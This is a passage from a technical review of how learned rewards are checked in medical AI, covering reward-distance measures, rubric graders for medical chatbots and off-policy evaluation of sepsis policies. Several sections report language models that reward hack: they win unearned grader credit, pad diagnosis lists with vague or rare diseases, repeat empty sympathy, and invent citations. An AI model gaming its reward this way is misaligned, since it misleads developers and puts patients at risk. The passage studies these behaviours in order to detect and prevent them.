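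A small example shows how a few questions can be enough. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of improvements in blood pressure and lactate, and clinicians want one unit of lactate to count for between one and three units of blood pressure. The tester asks which stay the reward ranks higher in two pairs:

1. one unit of improvement in lactate, or one unit in blood pressure
2. one unit of improvement in lactate, or three units in blood pressure

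An acceptable reward scores the lactate option higher in the first pair and the blood pressure option higher in the second. Any reward that does both must have weights in the right range, so these two comparisons are enough.

Brown and colleagues proved that short tests of this kind can verify exact alignment if the system acts optimally for its reward, if that reward is a weighted sum of features the human also uses, and if the human's reward is known. Observing the system's actions is not enough, because an action can be optimal under many rewards. These conditions are hard to meet in medicine because a neural reward is usually not a weighted sum of features that doctors use, and if doctors could write down their reward, the developer would not have to learn it.

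In *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) drop the last condition and ask the demonstrator to judge explanations instead. Their example is a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The records contain no dogs without people, so the algorithm might learn to stop only for people. In the test, the system shows its reward for a person with a dog and how much each feature contributed. The driver sees that the dog contributed little, rejects the explanation and chooses a better one from another reward that fits the same records. The algorithm then updates the reward and the test starts again.

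Explaining a reward's scores can reveal how it would treat unfamiliar cases without anyone having to imagine them. In the earlier example with correlated measurements, reward B was $2u - b$, where $u$ is urine output and $b$ is blood pressure. It scores all typical patients sensibly, but the explanation of any of their scores shows a negative weight on blood pressure. A doctor could reject the reward because of that weight, without seeing a patient with high blood pressure and failing kidneys.

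Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simple simulated settings. Every learned reward predicted preferences almost perfectly in the situations used to train it, but less accurately in new ones. Adding demonstrations stopped helping after 128 for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, but feedback on explanations did help. For weighted sums, each comparison of two random explanations removes half of the remaining candidate rewards on average, so seven comparisons would remove about 99%.

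The type of explanation matters. In one game, saliency maps correctly showed that lava was important but not whether the reward for touching it was positive or negative. The method also depends on the demonstrator answering accurately. A doctor who wrongly believes that a treatment works will approve a reward with the same mistake.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

All the checks so far cover only selected cases. If a trusted reference reward existed, a developer could compare it with the learned one in every case. But comparing their numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy.

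Gleave and colleagues solve this with a measure called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently at random, and $A$ is a random action. The extra terms cancel any potential-based shaping. For example, lowering the reward for every step that starts in state $s$ lowers the first term but raises $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount.

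EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the distance is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22.

A small distance limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

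$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

compared with the best policy for the reference reward $R$. The term $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of a step's reward. $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the policies often visit situations that are rare in the sample. Unfortunately, the guarantee is loose. With a distance of 0.22 and $K = 1$, the limit is 3.6 times $\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$. If every step's reward is the same size, positive or negative, no policy can lose more than 2 times that amount, so a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing. The limit starts to mean something only when the correlation exceeds about 0.97.

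EPIC also draws states independently, so it scores many steps that could never happen, such as a patient going from severe shock to normal organ function in four hours. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for steps this unlike its training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, use the probabilities of the next states. One version standardises a reward by

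$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is now a realistic next state, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as current practice. It then divides each standardised reward by its overall size, and measures the distance between the results. Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. EPIC does not provide either guarantee if the loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

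In the earlier blood-pressure example, adding 20 points for each success and subtracting 80 for each failure left the best treatment unchanged at an 80% success rate but changed it at 79%. The STARC distance between the original and modified rewards is 0 in the first case and larger in the second. EPIC doesn't use success rates, so its distance is above 0 in both cases. Because STARC depends on success rates, a developer should calculate it with outcome probabilities from the hospital that will use the system.

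In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less accurate in a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but a developer who rejected any reward with an estimated distance above 0.5 would have wrongly rejected the shaped copy.

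A more basic problem is that hospitals have no reference reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. But if doctors gave more treatment to patients who looked worse, several rewards learned from those patients' data can agree closely and share the same error. Distances between rewards are more useful for smaller tasks, such as checking whether a software update changed the reward or choosing a few dissimilar rewards from the many that fit the data.

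### Perturbation audits

Another approach needs no reference because it compares the reward with itself. The tester makes a change that should not matter and checks whether the reward's preferences become less reliable. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for language reward models in ten scenarios, including typing errors and different formatting.

For each pair of answers, the test calculates the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward assigns to the answer people preferred, before and after the change. The effect size is the average drop in this probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops. The reward fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses. A correction for multiple tests limits false alarms across the scenarios.

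Suppose the average probability in 400 pairs drops from 0.73 to 0.71, and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.10. The effect size is 0.2, and the drop is highly significant. The reward fails with a margin of 0.1 and passes with a margin of 0.3, so the developer should choose the margin before seeing the result. Reporting the average drop is also sensible, because a drop of about 0.01 in nearly every pair could produce a huge effect size even though it hardly matters.

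For a sepsis reward, a tester could start the four-hour windows two hours later, add normal measurement error to the laboratory results, or rephrase the discharge summaries before grading, and check whether the reward changes. This audit can find a fragile reward, but it cannot find one that is consistently wrong, such as a reward that always favours more treatment.

### Letting software design and select the reward

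Once a developer can score rewards automatically, software can also generate them. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, had a language model write candidate rewards for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. Each candidate was a short program that combined a few measurements into a health score and subtracted a cost for treatment. They scored the candidates on past records before training any policy:

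- *Survival*: does the total reward correlate with survival and a stable SOFA score?
- *Confidence*: is the total reward lower for patients whose measurements are out of date?
- *Competence*: does the total reward correlate with improvement achieved at low doses?

They chose the candidate with the best balance of the three scores, which for sepsis were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69. A reward that GPT-5 wrote without this guidance scored higher on survival (0.73) but lower on competence (0.50), so a developer who looked only at survival would have picked the reward that gives less weight to the burden of treatment.

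The scores are less independent than they seem, because the instructions to the language model described the same three goals. Like those of Tan and colleagues, they are also correlations in past records, so low doses look efficient if sicker patients get higher doses. The survival formula, as printed, gives credit for each step at which the SOFA score stays close to its starting value, so a patient whose organs recover substantially gets less credit than one who stays as ill as at the start.

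If a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be partly luck, so the developer needs to test the chosen candidate on fresh data to find out how good it is. Xu and colleagues call for prospective validation and human oversight before clinical use.

### Setting the pass marks first

With so many tests and margins, a developer can nearly always find some on which a reward does well. The remedy is to decide the tests, the order and the pass marks before seeing any results. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose such a protocol for safety judges, which are programs that estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer is harmful. Developers use these probabilities as a reward to train the chatbot. The protocol has four stages:

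1. Before training, fix the wording of the judge's question and the level of confidence above which its verdict stands without a second opinion. Confident verdicts must be at least 95% accurate on a set of test answers.
2. Find out in which direction the judge errs. The commercial judge Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and never confidently rejected a harmless one.
3. Train a chatbot on the reward and measure how many harmful answers the judge confidently passes. The reward passes this stage only if that number clearly falls.
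4. Have people label a sample of the answers from late in training.

The third stage revealed a difference between two forms of reward that the first two stages could not. When the reward was Jev's probability, the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, and seven runs clearly met the criterion. When Lee and colleagues rounded the same probabilities to 0 or 1, the number rose in both runs. Jev was equally accurate in both cases, so tests of its accuracy could not have predicted the difference. For a sepsis reward, the equivalent stage would be training a policy in a simulator before using patient records.

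The protocol also states which stages to repeat when the judge changes. A new version of the same judge has to repeat the second and third stages, along with a check that the old confidence level still works, while a different judge has to go through all four stages. However, Lee and colleagues fixed only the first pass mark in advance and derived the others from their results. Another group would have to apply the protocol to a new judge to show that those pass marks are useful.

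Pass marks would also have changed how the sepsis results look. Tan and colleagues trained policies on several rewards and measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations. Patients whose doctors departed further from the learned policy died more often. As a control, they included a policy that picks doses at random, and they describe its associations with outcomes as weak or inconsistent. But in Amsterdam, each standard deviation of distance from the random doses was associated with 27% higher odds of death, compared with 72% for distance from the learned policy.

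Random advice cannot save lives, so the distance must partly measure something else, likely how extreme the doctors' doses were. On a scale from 0 to 4, a dose of 0 or 4 is on average 2 levels away from a random dose, while a dose of 2 is 1.2 levels away. The same problem affects the finding that doctors who departed from the learned policy gave more fluid and vasopressor. If a policy mostly recommends low doses, any doctor who gives high doses departs from it by definition.

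Suppose the developers had required in advance that the random policy show no significant association with any outcome. In Boston, the policy would have met this requirement for mortality but failed it for the other five outcomes. In Amsterdam, it would have failed for mortality and for the time until shock resolved. The developers would then have needed a better measure before using these associations as evidence for the reward.

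## Checking reward models for medical language models

Clinicians can't mark every answer a medical chatbot writes during training, so developers use software, usually another language model, to do it. The chatbot learns to write answers that this model scores highly, even where the scores are wrong.

### How the scoring works

The simplest scoring system is an answer checker. It compares only the chatbot's final answer with a known correct one, such as the right option in an exam question, and gives 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a checker gives a sound argument and a guess with invented reasoning the same score if both reach the same answer.

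A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. In the notation of Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, training then maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{\le \tau_k}$ is the text up to the end of step $k$. Suppose a chatbot reasons that a patient has a fever and low blood pressure, that this suggests sepsis, and that antibiotics can therefore wait until tomorrow. A process reward model can accept the first two steps and reject the third, so training learns where the mistake is. The drawback is that somebody has to label the individual steps.

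A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria, and a grading model decides which of them an answer meets. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 with criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. Each answer had 2 to 48 criteria, with a median of 12. About 70% of the criteria described content to include, and the rest described content to avoid.

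Some verifiers also look up evidence. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Med-TIV, which searches a collection of medical texts, repeatedly if necessary, before judging a chain of reasoning correct or faulty. Training it requires only one label per chain, not one per step. When they used Med-TIV to choose among up to 32 answers from a small language model, accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA exam questions and by 32.0% on the MedXpertQA benchmark, relative to the small model alone. Training a chatbot against Med-TIV would be a harder test, because the chatbot could learn which errors Med-TIV misses.

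### One patient question, scored with a rubric

Suppose a 68-year-old man writes that he has had a urinary infection for three days. Since this morning he has been shivering and confused and has passed almost no urine. He asks whether he can wait for his appointment tomorrow. He may have sepsis and needs emergency care.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common scoring formula:

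$$R = \frac{\text{weights of good criteria met} + \text{weights of bad criteria avoided}}{\text{sum of all weights, ignoring signs}}$$

An invented rubric comes with two possible answers to a male patient. The short answer tells him that he may have sepsis and should call an ambulance now. The long answer explains sepsis sympathetically and tells him to go to hospital if he becomes breathless or his skin turns blotchy.

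| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Says that he may have sepsis | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists further warning signs | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the hospital will do | 4 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges his worry | 3 | No | Yes |
| Tells him to wait for the appointment | −8 | No | No |
| Tells him to take leftover antibiotics | −4 | No | No |

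The short answer scores (10 + 6 + 8 + 4)/40 = 0.70. The long answer scores (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 8 + 4)/40 = 0.75, although it may keep him at home. Even an empty answer would score 0.30, because it recommends nothing harmful.

The grader can make this worse by accepting "go to hospital if you become breathless" as advice to get emergency care now, which would give the long answer a perfect 1.00. Better weights would correct the ranking of 0.75 over 0.70 but not the grader's mistake.

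### Credit for things the answer lacks

*MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for this kind of mistake, in which a grader rewards information or an action that is absent from the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors build up during training. They trained copies of the same small language model on 12,519 medical questions with two graders, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the discharge summaries for Tan and colleagues, agreed on 92.1%.

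Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the chatbot had just begun to receive credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A grader that is right about 83% of the time on ordinary answers can therefore be wrong about most of the new credit it awards, because training favours answers that it wrongly credits. The chatbots' HealthBench scores also diverged. The score of the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the score of the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

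The researchers sorted 53,447 criteria from medicine and science that had been wrongly marked as met. In 36.0% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 34.6% the grader inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% the answer contained something related but different. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Developers can use these categories to write better criteria, for instance by splitting "names the drug and its dose" into two criteria.

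Using a better grader does not fix the problems in a bad rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot, while judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the version from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The long answer in the sepsis example has the same problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. The chatbot writes answers with access to the rubric, and the developer measures how probable the same answers are when the chatbot does not have it. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the chatbot learns the rubric's criteria. Across four training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, so they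 gave no warning. Because the measure depends on the rubric, it is unlikely to reveal something the rubric leaves out.

### Vague diagnoses and rare diseases

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to diagnose pathology cases. The model lists up to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, and requests further tests. A second language model checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list.

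The trained model exploited this in two ways. It gave vague diagnoses that matched many diseases, and the checker accepted them. It also added rare diseases to every case, since one would occasionally be right. Hua and colleagues describe both behaviours but do not say how often they occurred.

Part of their remedy is a reward that depends on the position $i$ of the correct diagnosis and the length $n$ of the list:

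$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.8 for the first list. A correct diagnosis on its own scores 1, and a correct diagnosis at the top of a list of five scores 0.715. Adding five more diagnoses lowers this only to 0.713, so the formula does little to discourage adding many rare diseases. Still, the average list had 7.39 diagnoses, compared with 9.56 when the model got a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. Accuracy after further tests was also higher (38.2% compared with 31.4%). For the second stage, the researchers raised $\tau$ to 1.5, which favours shorter lists.

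Hua and colleagues also subtract 0.3 points when the checker detects a hack. One check looks for contradictions, such as a diagnosis that is impossible for the patient's sex. The other compares each diagnosis with a list of related diseases from the original case report. A diagnosis such as "malignant tumour" would match most of them, so the checker rejects it as too vague. Only 384 of the 959 training cases had this list. Hua and colleagues tested the effect of the ranking formula but not of the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty helped.

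### Empathy with little content

In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to interview patients. A grading model scores each of the chatbot's replies from −5 to 5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each have a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to a doctor's reference reply 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores divided by 31, the highest possible sum.

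Early in training, the chatbot began to repeat sympathetic phrases while saying little else. One published example shows why this raises the reward. A woman with suspected narrowing of a kidney artery refuses a scan and asks for alternatives. The chatbot asks her a sensible question about her kidneys but ignores her request, and receives a reward of 22.3/31, or 0.719. If only its empathy score rose from 2 to 5, the reward would be 0.768. Raising its medical accuracy score by 1.5 points would have the same effect, but that is harder than adding another kind sentence.

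Lai and colleagues responded by adding a veto. A negative safety score sets the reward to −1, and a negative reasoning or accuracy score sets it to −0.75, whatever the other scores. In another example, a patient has severe back pain from a slipped disc. The chatbot asks about numbness and weakness but not about bladder or bowel problems, which can signal an emergency. The grader gives the chatbot −3 for safety and 4 for accuracy. The weighted sum would have been 0.30, but the veto sets the reward to −1.

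With the veto, 0.8% of replies had a negative safety score, compared with 1.8% without it. This is weak evidence that the veto makes replies safer. In 500 test cases, it would mean four unsafe replies instead of nine, which could easily be chance, and the same grader was used in training. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the score for emergency referrals was 54.4 with the veto and 52.7 without it.

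The veto also doesn't block replies that are kind and safe but useless. Removing the rewards for empathy and humility would stop the chatbot from earning points for such replies, but it lowered the HealthBench communication score from 47.2 to 39.4. People reviewed about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, and the researchers adjusted the weights and the veto in response. The researchers report that later reviews confirmed the changes had worked, but they give no figures for the effect of the reviews.

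### Invented support for correct answers

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) provides stronger evidence about a countermeasure. Its chatbot searches medical sources, answers a question and cites evidence for each claim. When the reward covered only correct answers, and not useful, economical searching, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

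The revised reward gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim passed an automatic check against its own citation, and it added points for well-supported claims. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. With the added points but without the citation condition, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%, so the condition made a clear difference. The HealthBench safety score rose from 51.3 to 64.5.

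A format check may be enough for simpler exploits. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reduced direct answers and violations of the required structure in two small models while accuracy remained good.

### Agreement between graders and physicians

HealthBench includes 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 widely used criteria. The usual measure of agreement is macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. Random guessing gives at most 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

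OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 cases in 2026. *MeditronFO* (2026) found 0.698 for the grader Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.672 for physicians judged against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a study of a Japanese version, found that graders scored lower than physicians judged against each other on 52 of the English conversations (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). Whether graders match physicians therefore seems to depend on the cases.

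Scores can differ widely even when agreement differs little. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235 across 78 cases. The scores for the two answers in the sepsis example differed by only 0.05.

Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is a lower standard than it sounds. Suppose each physician independently makes the wrong judgment 15% of the time. Two physicians would then agree in 74.5% of cases, but a perfect grader would agree with each of them in 85%. A grader that only reaches 74.5% is about as unreliable as a single physician. It may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of answers, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

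Benchmark scores also depend on which model does the grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, found that GPT-5.1 as a grader passed fewer criteria for every chatbot than a grader calibrated to physicians did. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) regraded the same HealthBench answers with three strong models from different developers and found that their verdicts varied. The newer HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its grader instead of GPT-4.1. The choice of grader also matters for regulation because the FDA's proposed competency assessment would begin with benchmarks.

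The grader that trains a chatbot may be much weaker than these. Lai and colleagues compared their training grader with physicians on 40 cases and report a rank correlation above 0.24, which is weak if the true figure is close to that. A developer should measure agreement with physicians on the criteria and answers that matter in training, including answers from late in the run.

### Whether a grader's reasons explain its score

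As with concept-based reward models, anyone can add up a rubric's weights, but an opaque model produces each verdict.

Many graders write reasons for their verdicts. Lai and colleagues require theirs to write an analysis before scoring, which they say makes the scores more reliable and open to inspection. But their own examples show that a score may not match the analysis. In the example of the woman who refused a scan, the grader criticises the chatbot in its analysis for ignoring her main request, yet gives it 3 for completeness on a scale from −5 to 5. A reader of the analysis would probably have expected a much lower score.

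During training, Med-TIV receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format, regardless of the reasons it gives. Chen and colleagues found that a similar reward made a chatbot invent more support for its answers, so the same could happen to a verifier. Access to medical texts does not prevent this, because their chatbot also had access to sources.

The researchers also tested whether each chatbot used its sources by replacing the documents it had found with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the chatbot trained to support its claims. It fell by only 5 points for the one rewarded for correct answers alone, which had mostly answered from memory and added citations.

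A developer could run the same test on a grader. If the grader's stated reason for rejecting an answer is a drug interaction described in a cited guideline, the developer can replace the guideline with one that permits the combination. If the verdict stays the same, the guideline probably wasn't the reason. The developer can also correct only the stated fault and check whether the score rises, much as He and colleagues did with their rewriting test. Until a grader passes such tests, its reasons are best treated as suggestions about where to look for errors.

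### What an outside assessor should receive

Lai and colleagues publish more than most: the weights, the thresholds, the grader's instructions, the code and the trained model. Even so, one part of their paper says that the grader scores five qualities and another says eight. An assessor would have to run the code to find out which reward trained the chatbot. The record should include:

- the full rubric with its weights, who wrote it, and the formula that turns verdicts into a reward
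- the exact version, settings and instructions of the grading model, and whether it is related to the chatbot (in Doctor-R1, the chatbot, the simulated patient and the grader all started as the same model)
- the rule for unreadable verdicts, which *ClinConsensus*, for example, counts as criteria not met
- every earlier version of the reward, with the behaviour that led to each change
- a sample of answers from throughout training, with the verdict and written reason for each criterion
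- physicians' judgments of the same answers, including how often the physicians disagreed
- the results of perturbation audits and of tests on the grader's reasons

The sample should include the highest-scoring answers from the end of training, where successful reward hacks are most likely to appear. Physicians should judge some of these answers without seeing the rubric, so that they can notice faults it does not mention.

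## Estimating from past records how the trained policy would perform

Even a good reward can produce a bad policy, for example when the records contain too few patients of some kind. Trying an untested dosing policy on real patients would be unethical, so developers first use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's results from the records of patients whose doctors chose the doses themselves. Developers can reweight the patients whose treatment matched the policy, predict what would have happened under the policy, or combine the two methods.

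### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives each past patient $i$ a weight:

$$\rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy picks the dose in the record, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that doctors pick it for similar patients. If the policy would always give a dose that doctors gave to 20% of similar patients, each patient who received it counts five times. With $G_i$ as the patient's total reward, the policy's estimated value is one of

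$$V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i G_i \qquad V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

The second version, weighted importance sampling, is slightly biased but varies much less from sample to sample.

Both versions lose data quickly. Suppose a policy recommends one dose at each of ten steps, and doctors chose that dose 60% of the time, independently at each step. A single mismatch sets a patient's weight to zero, so only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the records are usable, which leaves about 60 of 10,000 patients. If nine of them died, the estimated mortality is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 26%. With 18 steps, the maximum in the data of Raghu and colleagues, about one patient in 10,000 would remain.

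The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

If the 60 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 60. If 59 of them have a weight of 100 and one has a weight of 5,000, it is less than 5, and that one patient has 46% of the total weight.

Sun and Tang keep more records by softening the policy, so that it follows its own recommendation with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise chooses as doctors do. In the ten-step example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 raises the effective sample size from 60 to about 133, but the estimate is then for a mixture of the policy and current practice. Developers can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but biases it.

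### Predicting the outcomes

Fitted Q evaluation trains a model to predict $Q(s,a)$, the total reward from giving dose $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It repeatedly moves each prediction towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

which is the recorded reward for this step plus the predicted value of the next state under the policy. A record is therefore useful even if the doctor later departed from the policy. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the model's predictions, including those for doses that doctors rarely gave.

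The evaluation model should be separate from the one that chose the doses. A policy picks the doses with the highest predicted values, and some of those predictions are high by mistake, so the same model would repeat those errors in the evaluation. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that, for stroke drug policies, estimates from the policies' own networks were 5 to 131 times larger than those from separate models trained by fitted Q evaluation.

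Past records can't show how a dose would affect patients in a given state if no patient in that state received it. The benchmark ICU-Sepsis, which turns MIMIC-III into a fixed simulated population, assumes by default that such a dose has the average effect of the doses doctors did give in that state. This assumption is arbitrary, and it strongly affects how policies compare. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) found that under the default, a policy that chooses doses at random scores 0.780, almost the same as the doctors' 0.782. If such doses end the simulation instead, the random policy scores 0.008 and the doctors score 0.416.

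Clinicians can find other errors by reading simulated stays. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), they reviewed the case of a woman who had recovered well from heart surgery and whose doctors had already reduced or stopped her vasopressors. In most of the model's simulations of her stay, she left intensive care while still on vasopressors, which doctors would not normally allow.

### Combining the two methods

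A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ are the model's predictions and $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio for that step alone. Suppose there is one decision, and the model predicts 80% survival with the policy's dose. Doctors gave this dose to 60 of 100 similar patients, and 54 of the 60 survived. The model was 10 percentage points too low for these patients. Each has a ratio of 1/0.6, so the average correction over all 100 is 10 points, and the estimate becomes 90%.

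This estimate is right on average if either the model or the doctors' dose probabilities are right. But the ratios still multiply over a long stay, so the estimate also needs a reasonable effective sample size, as Riachi and colleagues point out.

*EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that agreement between importance sampling and simulation is stronger evidence than either alone. This is true for errors that affect only one of the two methods, but confounding can affect both.

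### Factors missing from the record

All these methods assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers this assumption likely to be false for sepsis. A helpful dose can look harmful if doctors give it more often to patients who look worse, as in the earlier example. Decisions to stop life support can cause a similar error, because the vasopressor dose falls to zero and the patient dies. If the record omits the decision, any policy that would have continued the drug appears to save lives.

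The E-value measures how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If a treatment appears to double a risk, the E-value is 3.4. This means that a factor missing from the records could produce the whole apparent effect if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of 3.4 each.

A high E-value can still be misleading. Rhee's study used 44,894 Korean stroke patients and a reward based mainly on disability three months later. When the reward also penalized early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), equivalent to only about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The approximate E-value was 18.37. After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that a model could predict from the patient's condition at admission, the advantage fell to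 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

The first reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for excellent recovery. The printed formula for the adjusted reward omits both, so this comparison changes several things at once. A second comparison, based on disability after one year, isolates the adjustment better. One reward subtracted the average disability of all patients, and the other subtracted each patient's predicted disability. The estimated advantage was 0.0133 with the average and −0.0004 with the individual predictions. Subtracting a number fixed at admission changes a patient's total by the same amount whatever the treatment, so it should not remove a real advantage. The original gain was therefore probably an estimation error.

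### Judging a policy by its own reward

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would score on whatever reward the developer chooses. If that is the reward used in training, a high estimate shows that training worked, but the policy may have earned it partly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. For example, if the reward is based on SOFA scores, a policy that improved them merely by giving less vasopressor would still score well.

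Totals from different rewards are not comparable, so policies trained on different rewards need a common clinical outcome, such as death within 90 days, measured on the same patients. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* reports estimated mortality of 11.3% to 17.2% for policies trained on seven rewards, compared with 14.5% for the doctors, so at least one reward seems to have led to worse treatment than current practice. An assessor should also ask for other outcomes, such as long-term dialysis.

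Even with a common outcome, the choice of evaluation method matters. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data, in which random policies sometimes beat the trained ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

### The AI Clinician's 2018 results

The AI Clinician's developers reported in 2018 that its treatments were on average better than those of human doctors. In *Rewards and reprimands*, a later blog post hosted by the University of York, the Imperial College laboratory wrote that the system had "successfully learnt optimal treatment strategies".

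The comparison with doctors used weighted importance sampling. The reward was survival, so the evaluation at least measured something patients care about. But with 25 possible doses every four hours, few records match a policy's choices throughout. Rhee notes that the paper does not report an effective sample size or a check by fitted Q evaluation, and that it did not test whether the patients' initial prognosis affected the estimate.

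Soon after publication, critics objected that medicine tolerates far less error than the commercial uses of such algorithms, and that good average results can hide strange advice for individual patients. In reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave more details of the method. It described the system as showing how reinforcement learning could make "useful recommendations towards optimal treatment decisions", a more modest claim than having found the optimal treatment. Three of the system's developers also helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns that AI can replicate bad practice if people use it improperly.

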